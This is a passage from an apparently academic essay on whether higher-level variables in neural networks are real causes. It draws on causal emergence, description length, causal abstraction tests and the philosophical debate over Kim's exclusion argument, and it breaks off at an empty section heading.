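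When states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, every state is sufficient for what follows. But state 1 isn't necessary, because states 2 and 3 lead there too. The four states score 0.5 with equal weights and 0.8 with the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas the two groups score 1 with either set of weights. The gain from grouping now remains when the weights match, although its size still depends on them. This is a real improvement, because it reflects a fact about the system, namely that the differences between states 1, 2 and 3 have no effect on what comes next.

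The revised theory divides the gain in score among the steps of a path from the finest description to a coarser one, and is no longer meant to single out one coarse-graining. Merging states 1 and 2 and then adding state 3 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 1, so the pair {1, 2} gets part of the credit. A path that merges states 2 and 3 first has the same scores, but {2, 3} gets that credit instead. Hoel notes that the theory assumes a chosen path and leaves the problem of combining paths to later work. He still recommends uniform weights.

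The possible coarse-grainings are also hard to search. Twenty states can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, and a layer of just 20 on–off units has over a million states. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), users of the original theory have to choose a coarse-graining strategy beforehand.

Researchers have applied these ideas to neural networks, but mostly to study the systems the networks model. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, intervened on a network trained to forecast air quality to find which monitoring stations affect which others. They also describe NIS+, a method that learns a coarse-graining from data by maximising the EI of the higher-level description. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, simulated a magnet on a 64-by-64 grid and found that EI per block rose from 0.03 bits for single sites to 1.46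 for blocks 16 sites wide, then fell to 1.08 for blocks 32 wide. Chen suggests that language models may also be best understood at an intermediate scale, but didn't test one. A researcher who did would first have to decide which units form a block, because the units in a layer have no natural order and so, unlike sites on a grid, no obvious neighbours.

### The shortest description

Minimum description length is a principle for choosing between hypotheses. It selects the hypothesis that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the hypothesis and whatever data it fails to predict. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total for a predictive model p as

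L(p) + Σ −log2 p(y | x)

where L(p) is the length of the model and the sum is the cost of recording each right answer y, given the input x and the model's prediction. A coarse-graining also needs a map from the network to the higher-level model, so its total is the length of the higher-level model, plus the length of the map, plus the length of a list of corrections. (Daniel Dennett used compression for a different purpose, to define which patterns are real.)

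The trained equality network shows how this rule penalises a contrived map. Its hidden layer has 16 units, and a rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 independent angles, so storing the rotation at 16 bits per angle takes 1,920 bits. The map in the triviality theorem instead numbers every input and assigns an activation to every mixed pair. A thousand inputs give 999,000 mixed pairs. If the network has two possible answers, a table of the answers takes up to 999,000 bits. A plain list of the results of all the swaps would take as many, so the map compresses nothing when written as a table.

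But a short program could replace the table, because the table's answers all come from the algorithm, which the description already includes. In a language that can run the network and search its activations, the program could construct the map by computing the algorithm's answer for each mixed pair and taking the first unused activation that makes the network give that answer. The program might be very slow, but its length would hardly grow with the number of swaps. To exclude it, we have to restrict the language, perhaps to linear maps, or penalize running time, which is much the same decision as choosing which alignment maps to allow.

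Even for simple maps, which one has the shorter description depends on the language. The rotation takes 1,920 bits to describe if the basic terms are neurons, but none if they are the rotated coordinates, in which case the neurons take 1,920 bits. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate another with a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language stops mattering with enough data. For a limited set of experiments, though, the translator may be longer than the difference in length between two maps' descriptions.

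Marty and colleagues point out that a model's length depends on the learner, whose basic operations may already contain knowledge about the task. A realist could respond by taking the coding language from the network itself. Weighted sums would have short codes because a unit computes one in a single step, and the maps that became simpler as Pythia learned would then have become shorter in that language. This seems the most promising way to defend the rule, since the language would no longer depend on what people find easy to read. The realist would still have to decide how long a code to give operations that take several layers.

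Which map has the shorter total description also depends on how many swaps a researcher counts, and nothing in the network determines that number. Suppose a rotation gives the wrong prediction for 1 percent of swaps, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per swap, while a more complicated map takes 20,000 bits to specify and makes no errors. The rotation has the shorter total only up to about 224,000 swaps.

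Marty and colleagues studied a similar switch in networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable clue, and small watermarks gave a good clue that required memorising many patterns. As the theory predicts, networks given more training data moved from colour to the digit's shape and, in other conditions, from shape to watermarks. A short model can therefore rely on a regularity that breaks down elsewhere. Similarly, a short description of a network could fit the swaps that researchers happened to try but fail on others.

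Researchers also have to decide what the description must reproduce, because reproducing only y = ReLU(h1 + h2) takes less detail than reproducing h1 and h2 as well.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that if we only wanted to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is hard to see what more we could ask for than a successful match between network and algorithm. But researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Tasks are also often vaguely defined.

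They imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs match, one of shapes and one of faces. If the child really compares the pairs one at a time, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect similar success on new inputs, because nothing about the network determines where the map should put them. If the network itself uses the variable, it will assign a new input a value without the researcher's help.

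Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such variables help predict when a language model will answer correctly. One task asked whether a price lay between two limits, and the proposed algorithm checks each limit separately and combines the results. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the variables in Llama 3 8B on familiar prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the task, such as replacing dollars with lira.

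Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's value from the new prompt into runs on several familiar prompts. It predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right if the outputs change as the algorithm implies they should, given that answer. The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and with a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers using activations at the end of the prompt.

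Each score below is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table covers five of the ten changes tested and shows the best of several confidence measures.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
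| Completing a sentence with a name, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86. Many internal quantities predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but the few that still did so on altered inputs were the ones that had causal effects on the answer.

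The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm was very incomplete. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the causal methods did no better than confidence scores.

In these experiments, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100 percent. Some variables in early layers had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using prediction to choose between variables with similar interchange intervention accuracy.

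That should help expose false matches, such as the map that made a review's topic control its judged sentiment, because topic doesn't predict the judgement on an unaltered review.

The test still depends on which new inputs count. Even the product h1 × h2 predicts ReLU(h1 + h2) perfectly if every new input makes h2 equal to 1. Huang and colleagues chose changes that keep the task the same and noticeably lower the model's accuracy. These requirements are sensible, but they come from an idea of what the task is. Huang and colleagues also predicted only whether answers were right, and they started from linear maps and algorithms that people had proposed. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions on maps to vary by task and by kind of system, and they tie claims about implementation to the aims of an explanation.

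### Measures tested on known systems

The correct explanation of a trained network is rarely known, so it is hard to tell whether a measure of explanations works. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems with accepted higher-level descriptions. The systems include gas particles described by the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, and a transformer with weights compiled from a short program for ranking numbers. For each system, they wrote by hand the map between the system and its higher-level description, and made deliberately broken versions of the explanation.

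Of more than 30 measures evaluated, only those based on causal abstraction reliably separated good explanations from broken ones. The others included measures that compare outputs on ordinary runs, such as a version of description length, and measures that compare sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states. This is weak evidence against description length as a rule for choosing coarse-grainings, because the version tested scored a model only on its fit to ordinary runs. A description length that also covers the results of interventions could do better.

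Six further experiments contained subtler faults, which were invisible in ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs, detected two of the six.

Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the causal abstraction error. It samples interventions on one or more higher-level variables, makes matching interventions on the low-level system, and averages the differences between the two results. It also disturbs the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. If this changes the result, the explanation has omitted a cause. The full measure detected all six faults, while a version without these disturbances missed two.

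About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. Rarer errors require more, in inverse proportion to how often they appear. If an explanation fails on one input in a million, a researcher needs about three million random trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once.

The researchers sampled the values of each variable uniformly, much as Hoel does, but the choice matters less here because an explanation with no errors scores zero under any weighting. The score of an imperfect explanation does depend on how often the sampling reaches its errors, so comparing two imperfect explanations still requires deciding which interventions matter most.

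The measure also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make a map complicated enough to pass, and that a test of consistency doesn't determine which valid descriptions are good explanations. For example, their benchmark includes two higher-level descriptions of the MOS 6502, the chip that the standard methods of neuroscience failed to explain. One describes it in terms of logic gates, the other in terms of the instructions that programmers use. Both are correct, but an engineer looking for a faulty gate needs the description in terms of gates, while someone writing a game needs the one in terms of instructions.

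## Do higher-level variables cause anything if the graph already fixes the output?

Many higher-level variables in a network count as causes if a cause is something that would change the effect if it were changed. The best-known argument against counting them as causes comes from the philosophy of mind, where Jaegwon Kim used it to question whether mental states have effects of their own.

Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, each a whole number from 0 to 5. The network answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 4 and "no" otherwise, so 21 of the 36 possible pairs give "yes". On one input, h1 is 2 and h2 is 3, and the answer is "yes". Did the sum's being above 4 cause that answer, or did only the two activations cause it?

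### Kim's exclusion argument

Nonreductive physicalists hold that physical facts fix all mental facts, but that mental properties are not identical with physical ones. Kim (2003), in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, describes the exclusion argument as designed to show that, on this view, mental properties have no causal powers of their own. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct a later version premise by premise. Each premise has a counterpart in the network:

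| Premise | For minds | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | No mental property is identical with a physical property | "Above 4" is not the same as "2 and 3", because 20 other pairs are also above 4 |
| Supervenience | Physical properties fix mental ones | h1 and h2 fix whether the sum is above 4 |
| Closure | A physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time | The output has a cause among the layer's activations |
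| Causal efficacy | Mental events sometimes cause other events | The sum's being above 4 sometimes causes an output |
| Exclusion | An event has at most one sufficient cause at a time, unless it is overdetermined | If h1 and h2 suffice for the output, nothing else in the layer causes it |

Kim argues that these premises can't all be true. If the sum's being above 4 causes the answer, it must also cause the output unit's activation, since that activation fixes the answer. But h1 = 2 and h2 = 3 already suffice for that activation. Overdetermination would require two independent causes, as when a dropped match and a lightning strike simultaneously set fire to the same house. The sum isn't independent of h1 and h2, so Exclusion allows only one cause, and Kim keeps the lower-level one, the values of h1 and h2.

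For brains, the claim that physical causes suffice is an inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* says it rests on conservation laws and on neuroscience's success in finding neural causes of behaviour. In a network, a researcher can test the corresponding claim directly by saving every value that passes beyond a layer, discarding the input and the earlier layers, and running the rest from the saved values. For a language model, the saved values include those at every position in the text. Under fixed conditions, the output matches the original bit for bit. Supervenience and Irreducibility are also easy to check, because the researcher has defined the higher-level variable as a function of the activations. The dispute is then mostly about Exclusion.

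One reply is that the higher-level variable doesn't compete with the activations, because only one event occurs. A researcher who sets h1 to 2 and h2 to 3 thereby puts the sum above 4. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that Kim relies on an unstated assumption about when two events are the same, and that this assumption could by itself rule out nonreductive physicalism. But even a single event may have its effect because of some of its properties and not others. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003) gives the example of a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet", where the loudness and pitch matter but the meaning of the words doesn't. So we can still ask which property of the activations mattered to the network's answer.

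### As specific as the effect requires

Stephen Yablo answers that a good cause is exactly as specific as its effect requires, which he calls being proportional to the effect. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being red is a better cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact conditions for proportionality. A property is proportional to an effect if the effect would not have occurred had only a less specific version of the property been present, and would still have occurred had the property taken some other specific form. In the network, "2 and 3" is too specific because 1 and 5 also sum to more than 4 and give "yes". "Above 2" is too broad because a sum of 3 gives "no". "Above 4" meets both conditions.

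List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, treat causes as difference-makers. Roughly, the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. The test depends on which alternatives count as closest to what happened; suppose they are the pairs in which one activation changes by 1. Starting from (2, 3), the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) give "no", while (3, 3) and (2, 4) give "yes". The answer might therefore have been "yes" without the exact pair, so the pair is not a difference-maker. But if the sum had not been above 4, the answer would have been "no". In this case only the higher-level property is a difference-maker, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

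List and Menzies say that whether exclusion holds is contingent. Here, the result depends on how the graph computes the answer. If the network instead answered "yes" whenever h1 was more than 1, the pair (2, 2) would give "yes" with a sum of only 4, so the sum being above 4 would fail the test and h1 being above 1 would pass.

Woodward begins with a weaker definition, on which X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. By this standard, the exact pair and the sum's being above 4 are both causes. Woodward then asks when an explanation can leave out the lower-level quantities. They are conditionally irrelevant if they affect the outcome but make no further difference once an intervention has fixed the higher-level variable. Here the answer is "yes" for all 21 pairs that sum to more than 4 and "no" for the other 15, so the exact pair makes no further difference once an intervention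 has fixed whether the sum is above 4.

Woodward's test applies to whole variables, so the last column below concerns the variable behind each condition, such as the sum itself.

| Proposed cause of "yes" | Proportional? | Difference-maker? | Remaining detail irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 is 2 and h2 is 3 | No, too specific | No | No detail remains |
| The sum is 5 | No, too specific | No | Yes |
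| The sum is above 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sum is above 2 | No, too broad | No | No |

Proportionality is more plausible as a guide to choosing explanations than as a condition on being a cause. Woodward reads List and Menzies as holding that a true higher-level causal claim excludes the lower-level one, which seems too strong. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro imagine a function that gives 6 for both 3 and 22. They say it would be absurd to deny that an input of 3 caused the 6 merely because 22 would have done the same. Likewise, a researcher who changes the pair from (2, 2) to (2, 3) and sees the answer change has good reason to say that the new value of h2 caused the change.

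Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the detailed one. Part of the case for using it is that people often can't produce the detailed one. Nobody can derive stock prices from particle physics, even if a derivation exists in principle. This reason is weaker for networks, because running the program produces the detailed derivation for any one input. The case for the higher-level variable then depends mainly on conditional irrelevance, which covers many inputs at once.

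### Which variables may compete

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that this approach puts too few constraints on the choice of variables. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" passed an earlier version of Woodward's proportionality test because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, even though the variable ignores every other colour. A variable with only the values "2 and 3" and "0 and 0" would do the same in the network. Under Woodward's revised test, an explanation is better if it captures more of the conditions on which the effect depends, which favours red over scarlet-or-cyan.

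Franklin-Hall also argues that proportionality rewards lumping unrelated causes together. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. "Red target, tickling or stimulation" then covers more ways to make it peck than "red target", but explains less about why it pecked on a given occasion. Woodward replies that these are separate variables, because an experimenter can set each one independently and block its effect without blocking the others. A blindfold, for instance, stops the pigeon from responding to colour but not to tickling.

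This reply is also a problem for the sum. A researcher can set h1 and h2 independently and delete the connection from h1 alone, and the sum isn't enough to predict the result. Woodward offers no general rule for when to combine variables. The sum can replace h1 and h2 if we ask only about changes to their values, but not if we also ask about changes to the connections.

*Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva 2020) discusses another challenge, Alexander Gebharter's argument that the theory of causal Bayesian networks supports Kim. These networks are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, and Woodward's approach relies on them. If we put "above 4" in the same diagram as h1 and h2, it adds no information about the answer once we know the activations. But no experimenter could change whether the sum is above 4 while holding both activations fixed, so the lack of added information is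 weak evidence that the variable has no effect. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* uses a similar argument to defend variables that describe whole populations of neurons in the brain. Researchers must decide what to hold fixed before testing such a variable, and its underlying neurons do not exclude it as a cause.

### When the remaining detail almost never matters

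Conditional irrelevance is rarely exact in a trained network. Suppose training gives h2 slightly more weight, so that the network answers "yes" when h1 + 1.2 × h2 is more than 4.7. We can still predict the answer for 35 of the 36 pairs by checking whether h1 + h2 is more than 4. The exception is (0, 4), where the plain sum is 4 but the weighted sum is 4.8, so the network answers "yes".

Woodward allows for cases where the lower-level detail matters only for rare values, or only outside the range that is likely to occur. Almost all arrangements of a gas's molecules consistent with its temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour, but a few do not. In the network, whether the exception is rare depends on the inputs. If (0, 4) never occurs in use, the sum is enough, but if half the inputs produce it, the sum predicts the output poorly. The graph determines which pairs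 are exceptions, and researchers decide how many errors they can accept. Woodward agrees that this decision can depend on practical trade-offs, but adds that the size of an omitted effect is also a fact about the world.

*Autonomy generalised* extends this to higher-level descriptions that are only partly independent of lower-level detail. In the altered network, h2 matters separately only when the sum is exactly 4, so a good description could use the sum and add h2 for that case. It could instead replace the sum with h1 + 1.2 × h2, which makes all the remaining detail irrelevant. An approximate failure can therefore mean that some detail matters, or that a slightly different variable would be better.

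Interchange interventions can test for such failures. The most direct test swaps activations between two inputs with the same higher-level value. The swap may change the activations, but it shouldn't change the output. A researcher could also report how often the output changes, and on which inputs.

Physicists have a reason to expect that many details will not matter. Woodward quotes Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks, because processes at very different scales of size, energy and time are largely separate. Nothing guarantees a similar separation in a trained network. Whether a detail matters also depends on the effect being explained. In the repeated completions about Richard Feynman, rounding did not affect the first 102 tokens but changed the 103rd.

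### If activations exclude features, what excludes activations?

All these replies treat causes as things that make a difference. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, notes that Kim's argument fails if causation is just counterfactual dependence. Much of the debate therefore depends on which account of causation is right. Someone who thinks that a cause must physically produce its effect can still accept Kim's argument, because the operations in the graph take h1 and h2 as inputs, not "above 4".

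But that standard also rules out h1 and h2 as causes, since electric charge in the chip physically produces the output. Block raises this objection against Kim. If a sufficient cause at a lower level excludes causes above it, the stored bits exclude the activations, the voltages exclude the bits, and so on down. Only the lowest level of physics would then have causal power, and if there is no lowest level, nothing would cause anything.

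Block points out that physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level. If Kim were right, we would therefore not know whether anything causes anything, and a tobacco company's lawyer could argue that nobody knows whether cancer causes death. Block concludes that we should reject the exclusion principle.

Kim answered that the properties of a whole don't compete with the properties of its parts, because they belong to different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 10 kg table with a 6 kg top and a 4 kg pedestal. Neither part alone could make a scale read 10 kg, so neither excludes the table's weight as the cause of that reading. Critics reply that the two parts together do make the scale read 10 kg. The sum in the network is a close parallel, since neither 2 nor 3 exceeds 4, but their sum does. If Kim's answer works for the table's weight, it should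 also work for the sum.

Kim also appealed to identity. If water is H2O, the two can't compete as causes, and causal power doesn't drain from one to the other. Block objects that many properties have more than one physical make-up. Diamond and glass are both rigid, and rigidity has the same role in the laws of motion for both, although their molecular structures differ. Kim's usual response is to divide such a property into several, one for each make-up. For the graph, this would mean that researchers who set h1 to 4 on different kinds of chip were setting different properties, which would make their experiments hard to compare.

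In 2005 Kim gave a different answer, which Earley quotes in *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry*. Kim argued that the mental doesn't collapse into the biological because biology isn't causally closed (biological events can have causes outside biology). He thought only fundamental physics was likely to be closed. Earley objects that the existence of a fundamental level is a philosophical postulate, not a scientific finding. Even if fundamental physics is closed, the computational graph is not, because the number of other requests on a server can change a model's output while the graph and prompt stay the same. The saved activations were enough to determine the output only because the researcher kept such conditions fixed.

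On each of these answers, if h1 and h2 have causal power, so does the sum. The exclusion argument therefore gives no reason to treat the graph as the level where the real causes are. We can accept that only fundamental physics contains causes, or we can allow causes at several levels. Most of what researchers say about networks, including that an activation affects an output, requires causes at several levels.

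### Designed and undesigned levels

A defender of the graph could say it is special because engineers designed it and ensure that the hardware implements it accurately, whereas nobody designed the features that training produces. In Woodward's terms, engineers make small physical differences conditionally irrelevant.

However, conditional irrelevance doesn't depend on how it came about. If training happened to produce exactly the weights of the hand-built equality network, every intervention would have the same result in both networks. The variables would have the same effects in both, even though they were designed in only one. Nature also contains many undesigned higher-level causes, such as the rigidity of a diamond.

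Design makes a relationship more likely to be stable, which for Woodward means it still holds when background conditions change. Researchers also know from the design which variables to check. These are good reasons to trust the graph more than a newly proposed feature, but they come in degrees and don't always favour the lower level. If further training doubled h1, h2 and the threshold, every activation in the example would change, but whether the sum exceeded the threshold would still determine the answer.

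### More causes than a realist needs

Conditional irrelevance can rule out some false matches that interchange interventions accept. In the earlier example of the idle gender neuron, g was the neuron's value and n controlled whether the model wrote "is" or "are". Copying a diagonal combination of the two from a sentence about a woman to one about a man changed the verb. But the original (g, n) values for the woman's sentence, (1, −0.5), and the altered values for the man's, (0, 0.5), both add up to 0.5. They therefore have the same diagonal value, yet the model writes "is" for the first and "are" for the second. Since fixing the diagonal value doesn't make the remaining detail irrelevant, the diagonal is a poor candidate for the cause of the verb.

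The result still depends on which interventions and alignment maps the test allows. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that if two inputs are always equal, causal abstraction doesn't show which one the model uses, so the test has to let a researcher set them to different values. Sutter and colleagues showed that unrestricted maps let almost any suitable algorithm pass.

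Even with strict rules, different effects favour different variables. Suppose the same layer feeds three units. The first outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 4, the second computes ReLU(h1 + h2), and the third computes ReLU(h1 − h2). A variable recording whether the sum is above 4 is proportional to the first unit's output, but the second unit's output requires the sum itself and the third's requires the difference. Woodward accepts that proportionality applies only after someone has chosen what to explain, and that this choice partly reflects investigators' interests.

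A realist could try to avoid that choice by asking for variables that account for all three units. The sum and the difference together would do this, but they determine h1 and h2, so nothing has been coarse-grained. The original activations account for the three units equally well. Interventions on either pair change the outputs predictably, so a realist has no causal grounds for preferring one pair to the other.

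## What could it mean to call a higher-level variable real?

If too many higher-level variables count as causes, a realist needs a further standard for deciding which of them are real. Several philosophical accounts offer one that works even for things we can fully observe. Depending on the account, a variable is real if it shortens the description of what happens, if independent methods detect it, if people can use it to produce effects, or if it belongs to an explanation that the network already contains.

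### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than an item-by-item list of the data. Nobody has to have found that description, so a pattern can be real before anyone notices it.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a simulation as fully observed as any neural network. Its world is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and all other cells are dead. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell along a diagonal. Someone who spots a glider can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way, whereas applying the rules to every cell of a 200-by-200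 grid for 400 steps takes 16 million updates. The rules are defined only in terms of cells, and different cells make up the glider as it moves, but Dennett counts the glider as real because referring to it makes the description much shorter.

The network that answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 4 is a small example of this test. If each activation is a whole number from 0 to 5, there are 36 pairs, and a list of the answers takes 36 bits. The rule "h1+h2>4" has seven characters, which take 56 bits as ordinary text, so the rule is longer than the list. If the activations ran from 0 to 99 and the threshold were 99, the list would take 10,000 bits and the rule only 64. Whether the sum counts as a real pattern therefore depends on how much data the rule covers.

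Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, follows Dennett but explicitly requires a real pattern both to compress the data better than a plain list and to support predictions clearly better than chance. James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Their patterns must be projectible, meaning that someone could use them to work out things beyond the original data, and not redundant, meaning that no other real pattern gives the same predictions with less computation. The product h1 × h2 is not projectible as a guide to ReLU(h1 + h2) if it has worked only because h2 was always 1. A variable that records whether the sum is above 4 and also whether h1 is even is redundant, because the sum alone predicts the answer just as well.

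### Is grammar a real pattern in a language model?

In a 2026 debate on this question in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* treats grammatical notions such as "subject" as real patterns in Dennett's sense. English requires "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. On sentences like this, the language model GPT-2 gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in all but a few cases. (People produce the right verb about 85 percent of the time.) A variable for the subject's number, with the values "singular" and "plural", therefore summarises a large part of what the model does.

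In one of the commentaries, the philosopher Raphaël Millière agrees but objects that "real pattern" is a very broad term, because many stable statistical regularities would also qualify. A grammar is more specific, since it describes the steps that build a sentence's structure. Millière would treat algorithms as a special class of real patterns and test for them with causal abstraction. For subject number, the test is whether interchange interventions between singular and plural sentences change the verb as the algorithm predicts. To exclude contrived matches, he would allow only fairly simple maps between the algorithm and the network and require correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

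In another commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether these patterns are supposed to be in the language that people and models produce or in their cognition. They also discuss the comparison with the Game of Life, in which simple rules underlie complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a simple grammar on top of a messy network. Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that, if the comparison holds, the formal grammar might be the deeper description.

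Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief, but we can still predict what people do by attributing beliefs to them. A grammatical pattern can likewise be real without matching any single mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald are more doubtful than Millière that experiments will cleanly identify the real algorithms, and expect "shades of gray".

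This deals with the comparison but makes it more important to ask where the variable is located. One model could store the subject's number along a single direction, and another could work out the verb separately for each type of sentence. Both would write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so subject number would be a real pattern in what both models write, but only the first would have a single internal variable for it. Interventions of the kind Millière recommends can distinguish the two models. The existing evidence for an internal variable is encouraging, since in the experiments on false matches, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects lined up with the one that changes the verb.

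### Detection by independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed robustness as a criterion for what is real, meaning that it can be detected in several independent ways. Hacking's argument about microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles rests on the same idea, that separate methods are unlikely to produce the same error by coincidence.

In a language model, the induction heads in copying circuits are a good candidate for a real higher-level variable. Researchers can identify these heads either by where they attend or by their effect on copying. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, every head identified by where it attends was also in the core identified by effect on copying.

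Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, objects that nobody can count detections of the same thing without first deciding what makes two detections the same. Mace is writing about patterns of brain activity. Neuroscientists can, for example, make active neurons glow green and then look for "the same" group on another day or in another animal. They could judge sameness by which neurons are active, how those neurons connect to each other, or where they send their signals. They can't reasonably require an exact match, because connections differ between brains and change from moment to moment. In practice, researchers smooth and average the activity until two patterns look alike. The sameness then comes partly from this coarse-graining, which may lump different patterns together or remove details that matter. Mace concludes that this is acceptable scientific practice but doesn't show that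 the patterns are real.

Induction heads largely avoid this problem because each head has a fixed place in the graph. If two methods both pick out the third head in layer five, they have found the same head. Directions have no fixed place in the graph, so whether two methods have found the same feature can depend on how similar we require their directions to be. Suppose one sparse autoencoder finds a feature for squares with the direction (0, 1, 0), and another finds a feature for red squares with the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, so a researcher would count them as one feature detected twice if the threshold were 0.7, but as two different features if it were 0.8.

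A realist can answer that effects are a better test of sameness than angles. Two methods have found the same variable if changing its value has the same downstream effects under either method's description. Mace accepts that function is an important guide but notes that neuroscientists still have to rely on similarities of structure or location, partly because they can't control everything else in a brain. Researchers studying a single network with fixed weights do have that control.

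Comparing networks remains harder. Mace draws on four conditions that Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 for classifying the internal patterns of artificial networks. A classification should capture how a network performs its task, ignore individual weights and exact activations, apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain why the networks succeed on new examples. These conditions narrow the choice without relying on what researchers find convenient, although someone still has to specify the task.

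The methods also have to be independent for their agreement to be strong evidence that a variable is real, but many of them share an assumption. Linear probes, learned rotations and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in activation space, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Use in producing effects

Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters have better reasons for realism than theorists do. Physicists looking for quarks changed the electric charge of a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real".

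Interpretability researchers do something similar when they steer a language model. They pick a direction in activation space, add a multiple of it to the activations at some layer, and let the run continue. In the earlier example where n controls the verb, adding 1 to n changes it from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are" instead of "is".

However, producing an effect is too weak a test of whether a variable is real, because almost every direction passes it. In the network that answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 4, adding enough of a direction (a, b) always gives "yes" if a + b is positive and "no" if a + b is negative. Only directions for which a + b is exactly zero have no effect. Very large additions also push activations to values that no input produces, so their effects may not reflect how the network normally works.

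Mace raises the related objection that a successful manipulation shows that something has causal powers but may not show what has them. In a brain, this is often because the tools affect many things at once, but in a network a researcher can change one quantity at a time. For instance, adding 1 to the idle gender neuron has no effect on the verb, so if a direction combines that neuron with n, its effect must come from n.

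Hacking's own standard was also stricter than the slogan. The physicists understood the effects of electrons well enough to use electrons as tools for studying something else. Steering a model towards "are" and getting "are" does not meet that standard. Huang and colleagues came closer by using variables located on familiar prompts to predict whether Llama would answer altered prompts correctly.

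Steering therefore meets Hacking's standard only in some cases, and even then it supports a different conclusion. Hacking wanted to show that electrons exist, whereas nobody doubts that a direction exists, because it is a list of numbers the researcher wrote down. Successful steering can at most show that the direction plays the role in the network that the researcher proposed.

### Explanations inside the network

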